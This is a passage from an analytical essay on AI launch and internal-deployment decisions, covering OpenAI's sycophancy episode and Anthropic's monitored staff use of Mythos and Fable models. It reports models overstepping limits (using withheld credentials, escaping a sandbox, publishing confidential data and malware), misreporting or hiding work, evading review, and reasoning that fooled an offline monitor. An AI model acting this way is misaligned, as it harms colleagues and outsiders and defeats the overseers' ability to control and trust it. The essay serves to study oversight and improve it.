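Invented numbers can show how much that missing list matters. Suppose 5% of updates have a serious behavioral fault, and expert testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 15% of the sound ones. Suppose also that A/B tests look good for 80% of faulty updates and 90% of sound ones, because users like many of the faults.

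Out of 1,000 updates, 50 are faulty and 950 are sound. The testers feel uneasy about 30 of the faulty ones and about 143 of the sound ones, so the chance that an update is faulty, given their unease, is:

30 / (30 + 143) ≈ 17%

Unease has raised the chance of a fault from 5% to 17%. Now suppose that the A/B test also looks good. If its result doesn't depend on the testers' feelings once we know whether the update is faulty, 24 of the 30 faulty updates pass and about 128 of the 143 sound ones do:

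24 / (24 + 128) ≈ 16%

The good A/B result barely changes the odds that the update is faulty, because faulty updates get good results nearly as often as sound ones (80% against 90%). It multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.89. A tester's unease is four times as common with faulty updates as with sound ones (60% against 15%), so it multiplies the odds by four. Even an A/B test with thousands of users may be very weak evidence about whether an update is faulty, because adding users makes the result more precise without changing what the test measures.

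For sycophancy, a good result with users could even be evidence of a fault. If 95% of the faulty updates did well with users, a good result would raise the chance of a fault from 17% to 18%.

Defenders of OpenAI's decision can also choose different numbers. If testers felt uneasy about 50% of sound updates, their unease would raise the estimated chance of a fault only from 5% to 6%, and managers would be right to give it little weight. The two sides therefore disagree largely about how often testers feel uneasy about sound updates, which a company could measure.

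### The cost of waiting and the cost of a bad launch

A 16% chance of a fault still means that the update is probably sound. Whether to wait depends on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the chance of a fault and r the chance that engineers would find it during the delay. Waiting is worthwhile if:

p × r × (cost of a bad launch) > cost of the delay

If an update has a 16% chance of being faulty and engineers would certainly find the fault during a delay, delaying the launch is worthwhile when a bad launch would do more than about six times as much harm as the delay. If they would find it only half the time, the threshold rises to nearly 13 times. An update that passed its A/B test and worried none of the testers has about a 2% chance of being faulty, so the threshold is 46 times even if engineers would certainly find the fault.

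Delaying a routine update by a week does little harm. Users keep the model they already have, and OpenAI was releasing a major GPT-4o update only about once every ten weeks. The delay does more harm if the update fixes a serious fault in the current model, if a competitor is about to launch, or if every week brings a new reason to wait.

The bad launch could reach far more people than any test. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the Times had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to the hospital and three died. Most of these crises can't be blamed on HH, which was fully available for only about three days, and the cases don't prove that the chatbot caused them. But they suggest how serious a sycophantic model's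 effects might be for a small number of users.

A company that can roll back an update within days can afford to take more risks than one that can't. This counts in OpenAI's favor, because its monitoring after launch worked quickly. But a rollback helps only if users complain. HH was so blatant that people posted its answers as jokes, but GG was milder and stayed in use. A rollback also can't undo the effects of advice that someone has already followed.

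### A hold instead of a veto

These numbers don't justify letting testers veto every launch that worries them. Such vetoes would stop nearly five sound updates for each faulty one. Managers can instead hold an update for a few days while engineers turn the complaint into a test.

Suppose a test written to check the testers' complaint fails 90% of faulty updates and 5% of sound ones. Before this test, an update that worried the testers but did well with users had a 16% chance of being faulty. If it fails the test, the chance rises to 77%. If it passes, the chance falls to 2%, about the same as if no tester had been uneasy. The table compares three rules over the same 1,000 updates. Each rule also blocks any update that does badly in its A/B test.

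| Rule | Faulty updates launched, of 50 | Sound updates blocked, of 950 | Updates held for a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore unease | 40 | 95 | 0 |
| Block on unease | 16 | 223 | 0 |
| Hold on unease and test the complaint | 18 | 101 | 152 |

The hold catches nearly as many faults as the veto and blocks less than half as many sound updates. But it depends on a good test. If the test caught only half of the faulty updates, 28 would get through instead of 18. "The tone has changed" is much harder to test than "it praises bad ideas", so the team should spend most of the hold helping testers find examples. Testers could compare the new model's answers with an older model's and mark the sentences that bother them.

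Sometimes the hold will end with the testers still uneasy and nobody able to say why. A sensible default would then depend on what could go wrong. If the unease is about a harmless matter of style, the launch can go ahead with the complaint on record. If it is about how the model treats people who trust its advice, the company should wait until someone can explain the unease, even though this will sometimes delay a good model.

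Testers' judgment would be more useful if they recorded their opinions separately, before talking to each other or seeing the A/B results. If two testers each had the 60% and 15% rates in the example and judged independently, unease from both would raise the chance of a fault to 46%. Unease from two colleagues who have been agreeing in the same Slack channel is much weaker evidence. The order of the tests also matters. OpenAI listed expert testing before A/B tests, but the Times reported that the vibe check on HH came after its success with users, when the testers would have been arguing against a model already favored.

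A company also needs to know how often its testers feel uneasy about faulty models and about sound ones. Learning this from launches alone would take far too long, because a company with five major updates a year and a 5% fault rate would see a faulty one about once every four years. Engineers could instead create faulty snapshots on purpose, for example by overtraining a model on thumbs-up ratings, and mix them with sound ones. If testers were uneasy about 12 of 20 faulty snapshots and three of 20 sound ones, the estimated rates would be 60% and 15%. Both estimates would be rough. With only 20 faulty snapshots, the true rate behind the 60% could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. Deliberate faults may also be easier to spot than accidental ones.

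A manager who overrules testers should have to write down what the testers noticed, why it is acceptable and what would prove the decision wrong. This takes an hour. Over time, these records would also produce the list of false alarms that both sides of the argument lack.

### What OpenAI promised

In its first explanation, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also promised a choice of default personalities, so that a single one wouldn't have to suit everyone. One it later offered was Nerdy, whose training reward produced the goblins, so the remedy for the first anomaly contributed to another.

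In its fuller account in May 2025, OpenAI said it would explicitly approve the model's behavior before each launch and treat invented facts, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block one. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' judgment, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, add sycophancy tests to its launch process, improve its A/B tests and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

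This commitment gives the critics much of what they wanted, but it doesn't specify who makes the final decision, how many testers have to object, or what happens if they can't explain their objections. Some flexibility is reasonable, because a rigid rule would be easy to satisfy on paper. But the managers who launched HH had also weighed the testers' opinions against the numbers, and outsiders can't easily check whether a promise to weigh them differently is kept.

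### What has happened since

Commercial pressure on these decisions continued. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the newer, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to the Times. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A warmer model would be an obvious way to reach that goal.

OpenAI's formal tests now cover more kinds of behavior. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has sections on deceiving users, obeying restrictions and misbehaving in realistic work settings. Sycophancy does not appear in any heading in its chapters on safety, health, invented facts and alignment, though its mental health tests with simulated users may cover some of it.

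The clearest case of a launch stopped over behavior came on September 28, 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. It was also better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, so OpenAI gave up improvements its customers would have wanted.

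News reports differed on whether this was a cancellation. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called it a delay, while Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI would not release the model. In practice, OpenAI moved on to its next model and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, seven weeks after the announcement. Seven weeks is a rough estimate of the delay the decision caused, although OpenAI may have planned to release GPT-6.2 around then anyway.

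The decision shows that OpenAI will now block a launch because of how a model behaves, whereas its 2025 process mostly reserved blocking for other dangers. But it doesn't show whether OpenAI would block a launch over testers' concerns alone, which is the harder part of its promise. GPT-6.1 did poorly on alignment tests, so the measurements supported the researchers' concerns. With HH, the measurements looked good and only the testers objected. OpenAI hasn't announced stopping any launch in that situation. If it has quietly held back a minor update for this reason, outsiders might never hear of it.

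The timing also made caution easier. NPR noted that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions. It also noted that industry leaders were due to meet President Trump the next day. In an ordinary week, a tester who is uneasy about a chatbot's tone has much less support.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. An outside regulator could fairly easily enforce a limit on measured deception. It would have more trouble acting on a vague feeling that a model is off, because it would depend on the company's own testers. It could at least require the company to keep a record of the testers' objections and the reasons for overruling them, and inspect that record after something goes wrong.

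## Staff use of models that can act on company systems

Delaying a launch protects customers but not the company itself, whose employees may have been using the model for weeks. The risk is small if the model only writes text, because employees can ignore an out-of-place mention of a goblin. An agent that runs commands and edits files with an employee's access can do much more harm. It may stop a colleague's work or make an internal document public before anyone notices the anomaly.

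Anthropic reported that its staff often gave Mythos Preview more access than earlier models and checked on it less because it was so reliable. The company compared the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who can put clients in greater danger than a careless novice because people hire the better guide for harder climbs. Suppose a new model acts recklessly half as often per task as the old one, but staff give it five times as many unsupervised tasks and each mistake does twice the damage. The expected damage is then 0.5 × 5 × 2 = 5 times as great.

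### The 24-hour check

Anthropic used to let staff use a model snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. It saw large gains while training Mythos Preview, so for 24 hours it limited the first usable version to a small test group and kept it out of agentic tools such as Claude Code. It wanted to make sure the model wouldn't damage the company's own systems.

Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. Anthropic described eight of them:

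- an enlarged automated behavioral audit
- a version of that audit with the model's internal signs of test awareness suppressed
- tests of its ability to evade safeguards
- checks for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities
- measurements of how well it could reason without writing its reasoning down
- a replay of a week of real prompts that staff had given to coding agents, with offline monitoring of the results
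- a review of its recent behavior in training
- attempts by security specialists to get it to steal cryptographic keys or its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model

The team found no evidence that the model had coherent goals of its own that conflicted with the company's, and recommended giving staff access. The model refused to steal keys or weights even under pressure, and in one case it told the user about malicious instructions in its system prompt instead of following them. However, it was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without a monitor noticing. It also sometimes made up steps it claimed to have completed, or submitted mathematical proofs it knew were wrong. Research leaders reviewed the recommendation, and staff got the model on February 24, 2026.

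The replay was the part of the check most like dogfooding, and it didn't need to imitate users because employees had written the prompts. But they had written them for older models, so they presumably asked for work that those models could do. The prompts couldn't show what staff would ask of a more capable model, or how long they would let it work unsupervised.

### What happened in staff use

Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in the monitored staff use that followed, including the reckless actions that the check had missed. Nearly all of them, including all the most severe, involved earlier versions of the model. The published examples are of several kinds:

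- Exposing internal material. While preparing some work for an employee, the model posted it publicly, which the employee hadn't wanted.
- Disrupting colleagues. A researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, and it stopped similar evaluations for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful.
- Using access that nobody had granted. In several cases, the model obtained login credentials that the company had deliberately withheld.
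- Concealment. In a few rare cases, the model did something it seemed to recognize as forbidden and then tried to hide it.
- Going beyond a requested test. A simulated user asked the model to try to get out of a secured computer. It succeeded, then published details on several obscure public websites, which nobody had asked it to do.

Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its assigned tasks by unacceptable means and had no separate hidden aim. The examples fit that explanation, but a colleague whose evaluation stopped is harmed either way. A company can restart the evaluation, but some of the damage is permanent, because the company can't be sure that nobody copied a public page.

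Anthropic admitted that it hadn't known how much risk these versions posed when it gave them to staff. It blamed the difficulty of imitating long sessions, the rarity of the worst behaviors, and the small size of the test group. The small group made the check safer but reduced the variety of work the model did. A longer check would give rare behaviors more chances to appear, but it wouldn't make the work more varied unless the company also included more people.

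During training, the model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%, always to complete its task. Anthropic had seen behavior like this at the time and found it somewhat worrying, but didn't know whether it would carry over to real work. It could have started staff on a version without network access, but that would have made the model less useful and the test less realistic.

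The company adjusted the training several times in response to the incidents and believes the final version is much better. It still thinks the check was worth doing and has promised to repeat it for future models, with rehearsals on earlier snapshots and more tests in the real agentic tools.

### What people reported and what monitoring found

Employees' main complaint about the final version was that it kept going when it should have stopped to ask for help. Anthropic considers this a more common and less destructive form of the same recklessness. Outside partners in a small pilot reported no serious incidents.

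Offline monitoring found more alarming behavior. Attempts to get around a restriction appeared in fewer than 0.01% of completions, which are single responses from the model; a long session contains many of them. The attempts were most common when the model lacked access to something it needed, or when a bug or outage stopped it from working. This looks like the persistence that employees described, so they had probably noticed the habit without seeing everything it led to.

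Clearly dishonest behavior appeared in fewer than 0.0002% of completions. For example, earlier versions asked to find security flaws in a program occasionally planted flaws and presented them as discoveries, though only in an isolated copy. At a similarly low rate, models put confidential information on web pages that outsiders could open, and the final version did this too. Clear cover-ups appeared in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, and none were from the final version. By the rule of three, this would put the final version's rate below one in a million only if the monitor had checked about three million transcripts and missed nothing.

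Employees could hardly have reported the rarest of these, which occurred in 0.0002% of completions, or one in 500,000. Someone whose agents produce 1,000 completions a day would see it about once in 500 working days, or roughly two years, and might have to read a long log to notice it. At a rate of 0.01%, the same person would see a case about every ten working days.

Monitoring covers far more sessions than people can read, but its published findings include none of the writing quirks that staff complained about. Anthropic didn't report whether a person or a monitor first noticed each of the few dozen incidents, so readers can't tell how many the company would have missed with only one of the two.

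### The 886 uses of Fable 5

For the June 2026 Fable 5 card, Anthropic sampled 886 day-to-day uses of a nearly final version and had Claude search the transcripts for clear faults that seemed fixable and for mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make. Anthropic then grouped the results and published the sizes of five groups.

| Problem | Uses, of 886 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stated an unchecked guess as fact | 41 | 4.6% |
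| Reported work as done or checked when it wasn't | 16 | 1.8% |
| Worked around a block instead of stopping | 9 | 1.0% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction or required step | 4 | 0.5% |
| Invented important details | 3 | 0.3% |

The model worked around a block in 1.0% of these uses, yet offline monitoring of the same model found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. Much of the difference may come from counting uses in one case and completions in the other. If each use contained 100 completions, and each of the nine uses with a workaround had only one, the rate would be 9 in 88,600 completions, or about 0.01%. Uses can be long, and one of the published examples ran to more than 480 turns. The two figures may be compatible, but the first gives a much better idea of what working with the model is like. Someone who used it five times a day would have a session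 with a workaround about once a month.

The monitor may also have used a stricter definition or missed some cases. The sample is a rough guide, because Anthropic collected it to show where the model fell short of human researchers, not to measure safety. Anthropic didn't say how it chose the 886 uses. Even if it chose them at random, nine cases are consistent with a true rate between about 0.5% and 1.9%.

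In these examples, finding the problem depended heavily on the employee's suspicion. In one, the model was monitoring a software release and reported that the release was healthy after checking for only one kind of error. It later undercounted the errors by a factor of 20. The employee kept questioning its claims, and the model eventually acknowledged that this was the third time such a question had "caught something real". A more trusting employee might have accepted the first report and made no complaint.

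In other cases, the model risked taking over an employee's browser during a video meeting, and tried to avoid a second human review of its code until a permission check stopped it. An employee who sees only the finished work may never learn that the model tried to avoid review.

### The record since Mythos Preview

Anthropic has continued to publish monitoring results. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, and the same is true of their later versions. The table compares the main categories in three cards, using the rates Anthropic gave for completions.

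| Behavior | Mythos Preview | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting around restrictions to finish a task | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| Overstating what the user had authorized | Not listed | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| Starting other agents with looser permissions | Under 0.01% | Not listed | Under 0.001% |
| Making up security-relevant information | Not listed | Under 0.01% | Not listed |
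| Exposing confidential information on web pages | Under 0.0002% | Not listed | Not listed |

These ceilings are too broad to show a trend. A fall from 0.009% to 0.001% would make the behavior nine times rarer but leave the first row unchanged. Anthropic also compared the models in words, judging that Mythos 5 got around restrictions about as often as Mythos Preview and that Fable 5.1 probably did so less often than Mythos 5.

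The rates also include failed attempts, such as several Fable 5.1 examples in which Claude Code's auto mode blocked the action. The rates cover more than staff work because the monitored records include evaluations. The oddest finding for Mythos 5 came from a set of math problems. Several agents were accidentally given the same workspace, and they began shutting down each other's programs and trying to protect their own.

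Changes in the company's own safeguards can also affect the numbers. Anthropic thought Fable 5.1 might be slightly more likely to distort a user's wishes when instructing subagents, but couldn't rule out that changes to its safeguards and to the subagents' instructions were responsible. Replaying the same stored sessions with both models under the same safeguards would help show whether the difference came from the models themselves.

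Unlike the two earlier cards, the Fable 5.1 card does not summarize staff comments in its section on pilot use, so readers cannot compare what staff noticed with what the monitor found.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026. According to the contents list of Mowshowitz's (2026) review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the new card again covers behavior during pilot use. It also adds a section on publishing harmful content to public software registries, after a serious incident of this kind that happened outside ordinary staff use.

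### Incidents that outsiders caught

Anthropic acknowledged in the Fable 5.1 card that recent cases "were caught by external evaluators, not by these internal evaluations." In one case, a partner was testing Fable 5.1 in a restricted environment, and the model read files outside it in one of thousands of trials. The partner searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same. The model hadn't hidden its actions or changed anything outside the test, and Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

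The others were much more serious. Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. The models in these tests had orders to attack something and lacked the safeguards of the public products, so the tests aren't a good guide to ordinary office work. But each run involved 10 to 34 hours of work, and the 24-hour check had failed to cover long sessions.

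Anthropic's accounts of who found these incidents are hard to reconcile. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that it had found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It found a fourth after assembling more records for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The statement in the Fable 5.1 card may refer partly to a separate incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported. By either account, Anthropic's testing before release had given no warning of behavior this severe. The company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty because of these disclosures.

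Once Anthropic knew what to look for, it searched about 481 million stored transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the search flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

The assessment also exposed a weakness in offline monitoring. Anthropic tested new monitors for sabotage and extreme recklessness on records of the incidents, but they missed the incident involving Mythos 5. The model's written reasoning had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation, and the monitor accepted this and concluded that nobody was being harmed. The true rate of a behavior could therefore exceed a published upper bound if the model's reasoning makes the behavior look harmless. A company could run a second monitor that is given only the model's actions and their results. That monitor would have less evidence of intent,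 but the model's explanations couldn't mislead it.

Anthropic's new live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught these behaviors. When an agent has access to real systems, blocking an action immediately is much better than finding the damage in a review the next day.

### Whether internal use needs its own approval

People who see internal use as a safety test can cite Mythos Preview as evidence. Staff use exposed behavior that a dozen specialist assessments had missed, and Anthropic then improved the model. A three-month approval process would have delayed these findings by three months, and if approval had been so hard to get that staff hardly used the model, partners might have discovered the problems instead.

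One reason to treat internal use as a deployment is that staff use the models for real work. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the models helped its engineers during prerelease testing to complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Mowshowitz cites METR's estimate that AI is speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. A company that gains this much from an unreleased model has a strong reason to keep using it, whatever the tests show. The model's mistakes can also harm colleagues and outsiders who never agreed to test it.

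Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives this side some support. It claims that known forms of misalignment are more likely to cause a catastrophe through internal use than through external use. If that is right, it is odd for the most formal approval to come only when the model is released externally.

Current rules require companies to assess the risks of using their own models internally but let them decide whether to go ahead. Anthropic's compliance framework covers two sets of these rules, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The California act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use and to send the state regular summaries of their assessments. It doesn't require them to get the state's permission before using a model internally.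 The European code is voluntary. Companies that sign it agree to assess severe risks throughout development, but they don't have to give regulators a full report on a model until around the time they release it on the market.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for catastrophic risks, requires regular risk reports. The August report covers some unreleased models and includes a section on review before internal deployment. The company's research leaders, whose own teams stood to benefit from Mythos Preview, approved its internal use.

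An outside approver wouldn't have had that conflict of interest, but might well have made the same decision, because the 24-hour check's results in February were favorable and included nothing that clearly called for a refusal. Requiring a signature before internal use would therefore have done little by itself to prevent the incidents.

Conditions on the model's access would probably have helped more. Staff could start with a version that works on copies of files and can't publish anything outside the company or stop other people's jobs. The company could then widen its access after enough monitored sessions without a serious incident. This would slow some work, and staff couldn't see how the model behaves with important systems until it had access to them. But Mythos Preview tried to get around restrictions most often when it lacked access it needed, so tight limits could reveal this behavior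 early, as long as the model can't get past them.

An outside body could still be useful without approving every snapshot. A company could notify it before giving staff a much more capable agent, share the results of the check, and report serious incidents within days. The body would need the power to suspend internal use and enough technical staff to judge when to do so. Such reporting matters most for models that never reach customers. Anthropic published the Mythos Preview incidents in a system card that accompanied a limited release to partners. If it had kept the model internal, the public might never have heard of the incidents.
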